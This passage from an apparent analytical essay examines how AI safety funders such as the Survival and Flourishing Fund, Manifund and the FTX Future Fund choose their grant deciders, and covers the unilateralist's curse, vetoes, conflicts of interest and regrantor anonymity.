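The three largest recipients of 2024 were the Center for AI Safety, its Action Fund and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Their combined grants fell from $3.85 million to $1.63 million in 2025, while the round grew by 81%. No publicly named Main Track recommender served in both years, although each panel also had anonymous members who might have done so. The Main Track gave the AI Policy Institute nothing in 2024 and $958,000 in 2025.

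The new panel may not explain all of this. Two of the Freedom Track's three recommenders, Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, served in both rounds, yet the track's grant to MIRI grew about 29-fold while its total budget grew about fourfold.

Mowshowitz had explained in 2024 that he held back on MIRI because he thought its case was already easy for other donors to understand and it needed more money than he had. He gave extra weight to organisations that were harder for others to fund. With a much larger budget, he could reasonably have decided differently without thinking any better of MIRI.

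The applicants changed as well. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, so any panel had a reason to value the organisation more highly than a year earlier. Organisations also ask for different amounts from year to year, and SFF doesn't publish the amounts requested alongside the grants.

Recommenders sometimes leave a project to others on purpose, so differences between their recommendations can partly reflect a division of labour. In 2024 Mowshowitz put much less weight on programs that train new researchers, partly because he expected other recommenders to prioritise them. MATS, the largest of these, got $639,000 that year and $289,000 the next, all from the Main Track. The Freedom Track's zeros for MATS in both years are therefore weak evidence that its recommenders thought little of the program.

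### More money and more proposals in 2026

The 2026 Main Round, at $63.64 million, was nearly twice as large as the 2025 round. But the number of proposals rose from about 120 to about 200, so the money per proposal rose only from about $286,000 to $318,000. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, said he would gladly have seen his choices receive vastly more money than the round would provide. Keen recommenders were again choosing among good projects.

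The main change was that each project was guaranteed less attention. The minimum stayed at 50 opinions per recommender, so twelve recommenders would give at least 600 opinions, or about five per proposal in 2025 and three in 2026. Many recommenders did more than the minimum, but they couldn't champion projects they never looked at. Mowshowitz felt he had far too little time, even though he had evaluated many of the applicants in earlier rounds. He wrote that nobody could keep 200 applications in mind at once and that the process was clearly breaking down.

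The curves may also have been a poor record of what recommenders thought. *SFF is very suboptimal*, written by a 2026 recommender, describes a colleague whose curves implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million. The colleague changed them after the writer objected. Another recommender, who thought he might be that colleague, said the numbers had made more sense in context. A cap like that would count against the largest applicants whether the software had recommenders take turns or averaged their curves.

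According to the same account, SFF had recently tried eligibility policies meant to prevent a large share of the money from going to advocacy. Such a policy applies before the curves are used, so an enthusiastic recommender can't help an applicant the policy excludes.

Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new platform, deals with the shortage of attention by letting evaluators skip applications, and Mowshowitz planned to skip any outside the areas he cares about. That should give each project a better chance of being read carefully by someone who understands it, but it also makes a project's chances depend more on whether the platform has recruited such a person.

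### What studies of research grants add

Researchers have studied the same choice between following one person's enthusiasm and averaging many opinions in public science funding, where the records are better. At ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy technology, outside experts score the proposals, but program directors choose the projects and don't have to follow the scores. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, 2018) uses the agency's internal records to compare the reviewers' scores with the directors' choices.

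The directors tended to favour proposals that reviewers disagreed about, especially when at least one reviewer rated the proposal very highly. If two proposals had the same average score, the one with a mixture of very high and very low marks was more likely to be funded than the one with middling marks from everyone. SFF says its own system is meant to do something close to this. The directors chose a different portfolio from the one that average scores would have produced, which shows that letting individuals decide can change which projects get funded.

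This applies only partly to SFF. Before deciding, an ARPA-E director who knows the field and sees all the reviews can ask why one expert was so enthusiastic. SFF's recommenders discuss their disagreements, but software then gives the money to the enthusiast's favourite automatically. In that respect an ARPA-E director is more like a regrantor with unusually good advice. Energy projects also give clearer feedback than most alignment research, because results such as a battery's capacity can be measured. Directors can therefore learn from their bold choices more quickly than SFF's recommenders can. And a preference for controversial proposals doesn't by itself show that those proposals turned out better.

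In a second study, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues (2016) examined evaluators by running a grant competition for medical research at a leading university. Each of the 142 evaluators scored 15 of the 150 proposals, producing 2,130 scores. The researchers assigned proposals at random so that novel ones wouldn't systematically go to harsher judges. They measured novelty by whether a proposal combined subjects that earlier research hadn't.

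Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They were also harder on proposals close to their own field.

The first result means that each person's score is already biased against novelty before anyone takes an average, so letting individuals allocate money doesn't remove the bias. Funding by the keenest recommender helps a novel project only if at least one evaluator is free of the bias or excited enough to overcome it, which is less likely with three evaluators than with twelve.

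The second result is more awkward for SFF. If specialists are the toughest critics of work in their own field, a project's keenest supporter will often be someone who knows the field less well. That person may be open to ideas that specialists dismiss too quickly, or may miss flaws that specialists would see.

The medical evaluators also judged proposals without knowing who wrote them, whereas SFF's recommenders usually know. Mowshowitz felt most confident in a project when someone he trusted worked on it or vouched for it, or when he could verify an impressive result himself. He tried to correct for the advantage this gave insiders but doubted he had done enough. A newcomer with a strange idea therefore has to overcome both the usual suspicion of novelty and being unknown to the recommenders.

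## Who chooses the deciders, and do they think alike?

Under regranting or the S-process, an unusual project needs only one keen decider to be funded, so adding deciders should improve its chances. How much depends on whether the new deciders would choose differently from the existing ones.

Suppose a project is odd enough that each of twelve people has only a 10% chance of backing it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. If they think exactly alike, the chance stays at 10%, because they all make the same decision.

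Real panels fall somewhere in between. If the twelve reach a single shared verdict on half of all projects, perhaps because they have heard the same things about the applicant, and judge the other half independently, a project's chance is the average of 10% and 72%, or about 41%. Five independent people would give it the same chance. Doubling the panel to 24 people who still share a verdict on half of all projects raises the chance only to 51%, while it would rise to 72% if the original twelve always judged independently.

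It also helps if a few people are much more sympathetic than the rest. If two of the twelve have a 50% chance of backing the project and the other ten have a 2% chance, the average is still 10%. But if they judge independently, the probability that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.5^2 × 0.98^10, or about 80%. For an unusual kind of work, the two sympathetic people alone give a 75% chance of at least one backer, slightly more than twelve people who each have a 10% chance of backing it.

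These calculations assume that everyone reviews the project. SFF's minimum workload in 2026 worked out to three opinions per proposal. If three independent judges each have a 10% chance of backing a project, there is only a 27% chance that at least one of them will.

### How each scheme picks its people

The FTX Future Fund invited its first regrantors, then let anyone apply for the role or nominate someone else. It promised that the group wouldn't be a "who's who" of effective altruism, and expected that many of the people its staff most admired would get no budget. The staff assigned people to versions of the program partly at random.

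On paper, this was the schemes' most deliberate attempt to find people unlike the funder. But the fund had no plans to publish the regrantors' names, so outsiders can't tell how many of the more than 100 came through the open form and how many the staff already knew. The staff also looked for good judgement about people and projects, which is easy to see in someone who agrees with you.

SFF has relied more on one person to choose its recommenders. According to Mowshowitz's account of the 2021 round, Tallinn listed people he thought would make good recommenders, with some input from other funders, and asked whether they wanted to take part. He then chose the final group using a source of randomness and several rules of thumb, which favoured a variety of perspectives and a mix of new and returning people. The randomness makes it harder for anyone to fine-tune the panel, but everyone chosen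 still comes from the original list.

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund describes much the same method, in which it draws up a list of candidates with the Funders and invites people from it. It named Tallinn as the only Funder when it opened the round, so the panel was probably in place before Moskovitz joined. If so, Moskovitz nearly doubled the money without helping to choose the deciders, though he could still decide how far to trust each of them.

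In a LessWrong post, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asked readers to suggest recommenders, or networks where it might look for them. It listed the expertise it wanted for the Freedom and Fairness Tracks and for its new theme rounds, from brain–computer interfaces to diplomacy, but listed none for the Main Track, which has half the seats in the Main Round. Those six recommenders were apparently chosen by the usual route. The post also reached a narrow audience, since many LessWrong readers already follow AI safety closely.

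The choice of recommender affects who applies as well as who gets funded. Liron Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, told the audience of his show about AI risk that he was a Main Track recommender and urged them to submit their projects. SFF allows this, and Mowshowitz recruited an applicant in 2021 once he realised he could. A recommender with an audience outside the usual circles can therefore widen the pool of applicants.

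Manifund is the most open about its choices. It sorted the 34 people it would like as regrantors in 2026 into categories. According to its short descriptions of them, 15 have been Manifund regrantors before, and Manifund's regrantors funded the early work of four others, who are founders or researchers. Six of the 34 work at Anthropic.

Manifund also has a category for people who would connect it to different fields, countries, organisations or age groups, and admits that it needs more of them. The only person in the category is a student on leave to work at Constellation, an AI safety centre in Berkeley that also employs someone else on the list.

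People with the same contacts can still disagree. Manifund's regrantors include senior staff at Anthropic, a filmmaker who now organises protests against the race to build more powerful AI, and a statistician at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. They would probably hold three different views on AI policy. Manifund says that being contrarian shouldn't rule anyone out, and it wants more regrantors who work on policy and advocacy.

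Its regrantors may therefore differ more in what they value than in who they know. That would weaken Manifund's case for part-time grantmakers, which relies on their finding projects that others haven't come across.

| | Who picks the deciders | How a stranger gets in | Are the names public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund regrantors | The fund's staff | Open application or nomination | No |
| SFF recommenders | Tallinn and SFF | Public suggestions for some seats in 2026 | 3 of 6 in 2021, 6 of 12 in 2024, 9 of 12 in 2025 |
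| SFF Speculators | Tallinn or an SFF adviser | No open route announced | Some |
| Manifund regrantors | Manifund's staff, and a donor for five seats in 2023 | By having $50,000 of one's own to give | Yes |

### What it took to get money in 2021

Mowshowitz doesn't consider himself an effective altruist, and he was unhappy with how much the movement shaped his first round. More than half of the $9.6 million went to organisations whose application titles used the movement's branding, counting Lightcone, which was then part of the Center for Applied Rationality. SFF has no formal tie to the movement, but Mowshowitz thought most of the other recommenders reasoned in its terms and only one shared many of his doubts.

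He explained this mainly by how busy people judge strangers. A recommender would first ask which cause a project belonged to, then whether the plan would achieve anything, whether the team could carry it out, and whether it might backfire. If a group planned to write papers about AI policy, recommenders could easily see which cause it belonged to and tended to accept that the work had some value, while a group with an odd plan had to explain why its work counted at all.

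The demand for a track record also worked against long shots. Small, concrete successes make a team look competent, but a team that tried two very ambitious projects and failed at both has no successes to show, even if the projects were worth trying.

Being known to insiders helped applicants at every stage. Insiders heard about the fund and knew what a good application looked like. If a recommender knew the applicant, or knew someone who did, a quick conversation could replace hours of checking. Familiar people also seemed less likely to do something embarrassing or harmful.

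Ought, the maker of the Elicit research assistant, is an example. Mowshowitz at first suspected that its product would do more harm than good by speeding up research that takes little thought. Others were more positive, and much of their confidence seemed to him to come from knowing the team, whom he had never met. He ended up neither opposing Ought nor wanting to fund it himself. A few months later, Ought received $5 million through the Future Fund's regranting program. One case can't show how much the two schemes' networks overlapped, but Ought was already known when the regranting program began.

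Reputation also makes deciders less independent. Mowshowitz wrote that recommenders fell back on impressions they already had, and that earlier funding decisions tended to get copied. If two recommenders have heard good things about a group from the same friend, their opinions of it are not very independent.

The recommenders were also spending Tallinn's money, so they tried to serve his values as well as their own. Mowshowitz believed that anyone who strayed too far could have lost much of their allocation and any chance of being invited back.

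This account comes from one participant, who had strong objections to the movement. He also praised the other recommenders for taking the job seriously and trying not to game it. His figure for the branding is a fact about the applications, but he was giving his impression of why those groups did well.

His test gives a much lower share for 2025. The only organisation on that year's list with "effective altruism" in its name, the Centre for Effective Altruism, received $117,000, or 0.3% of the money. Including Lightcone brings the share to about 4%. But organisations had good reason to drop the label after FTX collapsed, and any panel in 2021 would have known the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, both of which are on the 2025 list. The fall is therefore better evidence of a change in branding than of a change in who knows whom.

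### Do new recommenders bring new opinions?

SFF changes its recommenders from round to round, which should keep one panel's habits from shaping later rounds. It tells rejected applicants that new recommenders may see their project differently.

Of the six people the Survival and Flourishing Fund named in 2024, three served again in 2025. All three sat on the specialised tracks, Mowshowitz and Nell Watson on Freedom and Irene Solaiman on Fairness, so at least half of the specialised seats had the same occupants in both years. None of the people named on the Main Track returned.

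New panelists don't always bring new points of view. The 2024 Main Track included Scott Alexander, whose blog many effective altruists read, and Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the movement's best-known career-advice charity. The 2025 Main Track included the two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The four disagree about many things, but all have been prominent for years in the same few overlapping communities. If Tallinn's list of candidates comes mostly from those communities, rotation will change the panel's members much faster than its range of opinions.

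Mowshowitz is some evidence on the other side. He criticised the process at length in public after his first round, and was still invited back to serve in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

Zvi Mowshowitz has not taken back his criticism. Writing about the 2024 and 2025 rounds, he said that he had spent well over the required hours and still couldn't seriously investigate every promising applicant, so he inevitably relied heavily on heuristics. In July 2026, after his fourth round, he wrote that the opening parts of his 2021 account, which include his description of how applicants succeed, still seemed highly relevant. He also mentioned better software, including AI tools. These could help strangers if recommenders use them to read unfamiliar applications properly, but the number of applications that year left little time for that.

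He still views SFF positively overall, though he thinks there is much work to do. He is more pessimistic about new donors left to themselves. He predicts that they will mostly choose safe projects that are easy to explain, miss small and weird ones, and give a lot of money to bureaucratic regranting organisations that "make correlated mistakes". *SFF is very suboptimal* reaches a similar verdict on the 2026 round, calling its decisions "moderately good" and guessing that they achieved more than half of what a better system could have done with the same budget. Both writers had taken part in the process they were judging, and neither offered a measurement.

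### The people at the gate

Nearly every project that recommenders evaluate has first received a Speculation Grant, and Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the Speculators who make these grants. Speculators are supposed to weigh SFF's mission, Tallinn's priorities and their own reasoning.

If all 40 or so Speculators judged every request independently, a project that each had a 10% chance of backing would get past them about 98% of the time, so the gate would hardly matter. It would matter much more for stranger projects. If each person had only a 2% chance of backing one, it would get past the Speculators 55% of the time and then win support from a panel of twelve 22% of the time, so the gate would cut its overall chance from 22% to about 12%.

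Speculators are also busy and probably don't all read every request. If five of them read each one, the project with a 10% chance per person gets through only 41% of the time, less often than with the panel alone.

The same Speculators serve every track and theme round. SFF asks them to bear in mind the aims of the new tracks and rounds, but says they don't need to drastically change how they grant. A project on unfair treatment by AI systems, for example, must therefore first appeal to people whom Tallinn or an adviser chose for their general judgement.

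### Seats for people who hold a particular value

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) justifies the Freedom and Fairness Tracks by arguing that politics has tied some values to the left or the right, so a consensus between the two sides under-represents these values even if everyone would benefit from them. The fund therefore has people who strongly hold each value evaluate applications, without asking them to support left-wing or right-wing politics in general.

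The S-process never required consensus, since one keen recommender is enough to get a project funded. The tracks address the possibility that no such person is on the panel. Suppose that twelve ordinary recommenders each have an independent 2% chance of backing a certain kind of fairness project. The project would be funded 22% of the time. If three of them were replaced with people who each have a 50% chance of backing it, that would rise to about 90%.

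The Freedom Track seems to have made this kind of difference for the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own laws. In 2021 Mowshowitz treated it as a borderline case for SFF's mission, and a conversation with its staff convinced him that it wasn't doing what he had hoped. In 2024 it received $119,000, all from the Freedom Track. Mowshowitz was on that track, though, so he may instead have changed his mind.

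The Fairness Track made a bigger difference in 2024 by largely bypassing the Speculation Grant filter. Groups without such a grant received about 83% of the money the track's recommenders directed.

A year later this had almost disappeared. On the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list, only about $5,000 of the Fairness recommenders' $1.8 million went to a group without a Speculation Grant. More than a quarter of the $1.8 million went to two established AI safety organisations, the Centre for the Governance of AI and FAR.AI.

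One possible reason for the change is that speculators had learned to recognise good fairness projects, since the three that depended entirely on the Fairness Track in 2025 had all received early grants. The recommenders may also have had less time or encouragement to add applicants themselves. Two of the three named Fairness recommenders in 2025 hadn't been named the year before, and they may have had different tastes. The track funded more outsiders in the year when its recommenders mostly bypassed the speculators.

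The flags that applicants can put on their own projects don't settle the matter, since applicants lose little by choosing both. In 2025, $10.7 million went to applications flagged for both freedom and fairness, $3.6 million to those flagged for only fairness, and $1.1 million to those flagged for only freedom. Projects flagged for fairness received about $14.3 million altogether, roughly eight times what the Fairness recommenders directed, so at least $12.5 million came from other sources. Many of these projects would probably have done well without the track.

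The tracks bring people with different values into the process, but one donor, Tallinn, still decides how much weight each recommender gets. In 2025, the three Fairness recommenders ended up with the smallest share of the round.

### Separate rounds for separate causes

The three theme rounds of 2026, on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, go further than the tracks. SFF selects separate recommenders for each round, based on their knowledge of its subject. Each round has an expected budget of $2–4 million from Tallinn. SFF said it wanted to support work that may not have been funded in its earlier rounds.

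Animal welfare shows how the organisers can change what counts as relevant. In 2021 Mowshowitz sorted the applications into groups, including one for worthwhile causes unrelated to SFF's mission. No animal charities had applied, but he wrote that he would have put them there. SFF now counts animals as part of its mission, because it aims to support all sentient life and is highly confident that animals are sentient. It adds that how people treat animals today may influence the values that go into AI systems. New recommenders working to the old brief might never have made this change.

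A project in a theme round has fewer recommenders who can fund it, because only the theme's own recommenders consider it, while twelve recommenders in three tracks can fund a project in the Main Round. Experts are more likely to understand the work, but evaluators in the medical grant competition described in the previous section were harder on proposals close to their own field. Applicants still have to get past the general Speculators, who can send a project to a theme round even if its team applied to the Main Round.

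The human enhancement round matters most for AI safety. Its organisers argue that more intelligent people would have a better chance of keeping pace with AI. The 2025 round had already funded some work of this kind, at the fertility company Ovelle Bio. The climate change and animal welfare rounds mostly add causes rather than AI research agendas, though some of their grants may involve AI. SFF plans to announce the theme grants by the end of November 2026 and pay them by the end of March 2027, so nobody can yet judge these rounds by what they funded.

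### Letting donors bring their own evaluators

Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new platform, gives donors a say in who the deciders are. It recruits its own evaluators, but donors can choose whose advice to follow and bring in their own. Anyone giving away at least $100,000 this year can take part as a funder. The organizers also plan to drop the rule that every project must first win an early grant. A project that Tallinn's advisers would never have noticed could therefore reach an evaluator another donor trusts.

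This will add variety only if the donors know different people. Mowshowitz expects much of the new money to come from people selling shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, many of whom presumably have colleagues and friends in common.

Some evaluators also take part in more than one scheme. Habryka was an SFF recommender in 2021 and says he has helped distribute more than $150 million through SFF and three other funds. He is also on Manifund's list of people it would like as regrantors. Mowshowitz is an evaluator for both SFF and Lightcone Commons. A team that fails to impress one of them in one scheme may face the same evaluator in another.

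Manifund has tried to limit this. It tended to choose people who have few other ways to make grants, and says that its list doesn't overlap much with Lightcone Commons' evaluators. If the two groups also have different opinions, an unusual project gets two fairly separate chances at funding.

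## What goes wrong when one person can approve a grant?

When one keen evaluator can approve a grant alone, unusual work can get funded even if everyone else doubts it. Harmful projects can also get funded this way, and each extra person with that power adds another chance that someone will misjudge one.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed the general form of this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and all of them want what is best for everyone. Each honestly estimates how much good the action would do and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, but one positive estimate is enough for the action to happen. A harmful action can therefore go ahead because one person overestimated its value, even if everyone else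 judged it correctly.

One example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other settlers could have done the same. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Nobody in the model is selfish, and the estimates aren't biased towards action. As a group grows, the average of its members' estimates tends to get closer to the truth, while the highest estimate tends to rise further above it.

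### The same odds for good and bad projects

Suppose a useless project has a value of zero, a harmful one has a negative value, and evaluators' estimates are typically off by about one unit. If a harmful project's true value is −1, each evaluator has about a 16% chance of thinking it worthwhile. If four evaluators can each approve it alone, it has about a 50% chance of being funded. With twelve, the chance is 87%.

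A good project may have a true value of +1 but a subject so unfamiliar that evaluators tend to mark it down by two units. Their estimates then centre on −1, as they do for the harmful project, so the two have the same chances of approval. The table applies the model to both, and to a good project that evaluators don't mark down.

| Who must approve | Harmful project, or an underrated good one | Good project judged fairly |
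|---|---|---|
| One evaluator, with no others to ask | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of four | 50% | Over 99% |
| Any one of twelve | 87% | Over 99% |
| Any one of four, each using a higher bar | 9% | 94% |
| At least three of four | 1% | 88% |

Bostrom and colleagues borrowed the remedy of a higher bar from auctions, where sensible bidders offer less than they think an item is worth because the winner has probably overestimated it. Similarly, a regrantor could ask how good a project is likely to be if everyone else has passed on it. With four people, the best rule in their model is to act only when the estimated value is above 1, rather than above 0.

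This works very well for projects that evaluators judge fairly, but it cuts the underrated project's chances from 50% to 9%, which defeats one of the main purposes of delegation. The best bar also depends on how common harmful projects are. The model assumes they are as common as useful ones, which seems far too pessimistic for AI safety proposals, so regrantors would need a smaller adjustment.

### Which grants can do harm

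Most bad grants only waste money. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but thought that society often catches such mistakes later. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to find such problems. Similarly, each entrepreneur is probably too optimistic, but it is good that they try.

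A summer stipend for a student is like the malaria drug, since supervisors and reviewers will judge the work before anyone relies on it. Armstrong was more worried about rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and thought future AI belonged in all three groups. In AI safety, worrying grants might include those for research that also makes AI systems more capable, or for publishing dangerous biological knowledge. An early grant is hard to reverse once its results are public.

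People can also disagree about whether a grant is harmful. One SFF recommender at first suspected that Ought's research assistant would do more harm than good. Even if he was right, he could not have stopped the Future Fund's later grant to it.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong essay, objects that people who act against the consensus, such as Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, have often done great good. It argues that conformity, punishment and lack of funding already discourage independent action, so a principle that discourages it further would mostly slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues had conceded that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past, although people may remember its successes better than its failures, and that the curse may have offset too much deference.

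Whether that applies to AI safety funding depends on how conformist the funders already are. Evidence that evaluators mark down novel work and rely on reputation suggests that they are fairly conformist, which favours letting one person approve most grants. This argument is weaker for the few grants that could do serious damage, because the harm from one of them could outweigh the benefits of many good grants.

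One reply to the essay pointed out that the curse assumes everyone wants the same thing. Manifund's regrantors probably disagree about AI policy, so one could in good faith fund advocacy that another thinks is harmful. Sharing information wouldn't settle a disagreement about values, and the program could fund both sides.

### What a light veto costs

The Future Fund and Manifund both let one person choose a grant, which staff can then refuse. Neither gives the other regrantors a veto. Under the model, that would be a mistake, because if any one of twelve people could block a project, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, they would block a good project 72% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treated this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since the most mistaken pessimist decides.

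A single screener with a veto can stop most harmful grants, but will also stop some useful ones. Suppose there are 100 unusual proposals, 95 useful and five harmful, and each has a 72% chance of finding a backer among twelve regrantors. Without a veto, about 68 useful projects and three or four harmful ones get money. If the screener stops 80% of the harmful projects and 10% of the useful ones, about 61 useful projects and usually at most one harmful project get money. The veto therefore blocks about seven useful grants and about three harmful ones, which is worthwhile if a harmful grant does at least two and a half times as much damage as a useful one does good.

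The veto blocks many more useful grants if the screener can't tell a harmful project from a strange one. If the screener refused half of the useful projects, the veto would block 34 useful grants to prevent the same three harmful ones. It would then be worthwhile only if a harmful grant did about twelve times as much damage as a useful one does good.

The Future Fund's staff seem to have recognised this drawback. Beckstead and colleagues reported that few of the recommended grants looked harmful or inappropriate and that screening had removed some of those, but that it may also have "weeded out worthwhile grants where we were unsure about downsides". They didn't say how many grants they had refused, so nobody outside the fund can work out the ratio of harmful to worthwhile ones.

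A fund's staff are most likely to be unsure about a project's downsides when the project is unfamiliar. Their veto would rarely affect grants they would have made themselves, and would mainly block the projects for which the fund needed regrantors with different opinions. Staff would block fewer of these projects if they refused only when they saw a specific way the project could do harm, rather than whenever they were in doubt.

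Refusing a grant also carries less risk for the screener than approving one. If a grant goes badly, people will ask who approved it, but few will hear about a good project that the screener turned down.

SFF recommenders have no equivalent check, because their curves can't go below zero. A recommender who thinks a project is harmful can argue against it in the meetings, and the Funders can later refuse to pay. Unlike separate regrantor budgets, the meetings help with the curse, because an enthusiast hears the objections before the numbers are final. Manifund's public comments can do the same, but only if someone with an objection reads the proposal in time.

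### Funding friends, colleagues and one's own projects

The unilateralist's curse affects even people with no stake in the project, and a stake makes it worse. If a regrantor's hopes for a colleague's work raise their estimate by one unit, their chance of approving the harmful project in the example rises from 16% to 50%, about the same as the chance that at least one of four disinterested people would approve it.

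The S-process bars recommenders from funding a project if they have a conflict of interest, and the others can still fund it. In a small research field, though, the barred recommender may be the only one who understands the work.

Regranting relies on personal contacts, so a ban on funding acquaintances would be especially damaging. When Aschenbrenner and Beckstead announced the Future Fund's regranting program, a donor who was already making small grants in AI alignment replied that such a ban would have blocked several of their most promising grants. The donor suggested clearly marking grants to acquaintances and staking more of the regrantor's reputation on them. Aschenbrenner answered that regrantors could fund people they knew but had to disclose any conflict of interest, and that the fund might refuse the grant because of it.

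Manifund goes further and lets regrantors fund their own projects, with more scrutiny from its staff before the money goes out. It asks regrantors to describe any conflict of interest on its grant form. Some regrantors also set their own limits. Ryan Kidd wrote on Manifund's site that he had funded only part of a project assessing the impact of AI safety organisations, partly to reduce his conflict of interest. He listed his roles, including co-director of MATS, which is one such organisation. Partial funding is a sensible precaution because another funder must then also decide that the project is worth supporting.

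One grant on Manifund's list of early successes shows how disclosure works when nobody else has to agree to a grant. In January 2024 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $190,000 to a project led by Alex Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Nat Li, an undergraduate there. The money would pay consultants and contractors to write questions testing whether AI models know things that would help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Pan and Li then planned to find ways of making models forget those things.

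Hendrycks's conflict statement for the Manifund grant *Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs* reads, "I will be helping advise this project." Rachel Weinberg approved the grant for Manifund because such research fell within the charity's scope. She cut the amount from $280,000 to $190,000, but only because that was all the money left for regrantors. Her published comment doesn't mention the conflict, though Manifund's staff may have discussed it in private.

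*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the result of the project, appeared two months later. It is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, and Hendrycks is among its authors. The Center for AI Safety's fundraising page on Manifund lists the benchmark as the center's own work and Hendrycks as the last author, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher. TIME described the research as the work of the center and Scale AI, a data company. His statement that he would advise the project was therefore true, but it gave readers little idea of how closely he and his organisation would be tied to the result. He may not have known this himself when he wrote it.

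There is no sign that Hendrycks or the center took any of the money. They did gain credit for a successful paper, which matters to a research organisation that has to raise funds. The project seems to have gone well. Manifund wrote in 2026 that the benchmark had become the standard test of hazardous knowledge for researchers studying how to make models forget things. Manifund named Hendrycks as the regrantor but left out the conflict, so a donor reading the account would think an outsider had spotted the project.

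The grant also carried a risk, because a collection of questions about weapons could be useful to people who want to cause harm. The proposal dealt with this by limiting the questions to background knowledge that isn't dangerous on its own. Hendrycks listed only the project's complexity and short timeline as reservations. He may well have been right about the danger, but he was judging it while wanting the project to go ahead.

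Under SFF's rules, Hendrycks would have had to stand aside and another recommender would have had to support the project. That might have taken months, and he argued that timing mattered because the US government had just asked its standards agency for guidance on such models. A quicker safeguard would be to require a second regrantor's approval whenever the first declares a conflict. This would probably be a small burden for Manifund, since most of the money in its latest cycle went to projects that more than one regrantor supported.

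### Should regrantors be anonymous?

The Future Fund published a page of its regrants but decided not to publish a list of its regrantors. When a reader of the update by Beckstead and colleagues asked for the regrantors' email addresses by subject, Jeff Kaufman guessed that a public list would overwhelm them with requests. He wrote that the point of regranting was for people to use their local knowledge, which is different from making them ordinary grantmakers.

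Ryan Carey thought a public list of regrantors would make the program easy to game. Gavin, another reader, imagined an applicant studying a regrantor's whole blog to design the perfect pitch. Carey also thought a public list would make it more likely that a single regrantor would fund something harmful. This follows from the unilateralist's curse, because an applicant with a list of 100 names can keep asking until one says yes, while an applicant who doesn't know the names has to wait for a regrantor to approach them.

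He also worried about the regrantors' social lives, because in a community where friends are often colleagues, any new acquaintance might be after money. A former grantmaker had told him that they quit partly because of the flattery, and he thought he would probably refuse to be a public regrantor himself. A Long-Term Future Fund supporter in the discussion shared the worry but wasn't sure it was worse than the usual situation in which one person wants advice, a job or an introduction from another.

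Keeping regrantors' names secret also causes problems. Gavin listed favouritism, too little accountability, and people working hard to socialise in the San Francisco Bay Area in the hope of meeting the right person. He thought the open call had balanced these by giving strangers another way to apply. But the call had closed in March, and the staff had no plans for another in the next couple of months and had dropped the public form for recommending grants. By July, a stranger mostly had to hope that a regrantor would find them. Gavin suggested that regrantors could post anonymous descriptions of what they were looking for, with an application form, which would have let strangers apply without learning whom to flatter.

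Manifund names the regrantor with every grant so that the public can comment, hold regrantors to account and see their track records. Outsiders can check the Hendrycks grant only because of this policy. If a Future Fund regrantor had made the same grant, the fund's staff would have known about the conflict, but readers would have had no name to compare with the paper's author list.

Manifund names its regrantors publicly and has still found some every year since 2023. This is only weak evidence against Gavin's worry, because people who would hate the attention probably never signed up.

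The public record can also put off applicants. The forum post *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* explains that several people had avoided applying because they didn't want a public report. An applicant might worry about future employers, or be seeking money for mental health support. Regranting is supposed to be good at reaching individuals and newcomers, who have more reason than an established organisation to fear a permanent web page about their finances.

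Manifund suggests three other funders for grants that shouldn't be made public, but the Long-Term Future Fund has closed, SFF can take months, and Coefficient Giving mostly makes much larger grants. A regrantor who finds a sensitive project can therefore do little more than recommend it to someone else. This is a loss for a student who wants privacy, but it may be an advantage when research is too dangerous to describe in public, because more than one person will probably consider the risks before anyone funds it.

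## Did these schemes fund agendas that would otherwise have gone without?

People who defend letting one person approve a grant usually point to successes, in which a regrantor gave a few thousand dollars to an unknown researcher who now leads a respected organisation. A story like that can support three very different claims:

- The regrantor paid first, and other funders would soon have paid anyway.
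- Nobody else would have paid, or not in time.
- The work belongs to an agenda that the central funder doesn't support.

If regrantors fund an agenda early and Coefficient Giving later takes it up, the regrantors have widened the range of funded agendas only until Coefficient starts funding it, unless the agenda would have ended without them. An agenda that Coefficient will never support needs other donors for as long as it lasts.

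### Timaeus before the $160 million

In the summer of 2023, Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues applied on Manifund for six months of funding to find out whether a new agenda, developmental interpretability, was viable. They wanted to study how a neural network's structure forms during training, instead of examining only the finished network. They expected to find phase transitions, or sudden reorganisations, and planned to detect them with singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics. They had no other funding, but they had already sent similar requests to SFF and Lightspeed Grants.

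Four regrantors gave Timaeus $143,000, most of it from Evan Hubinger. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS, so he knew more about him than most funders could. SFF gave Timaeus $455,000 later that autumn, a few months after the regrantors.

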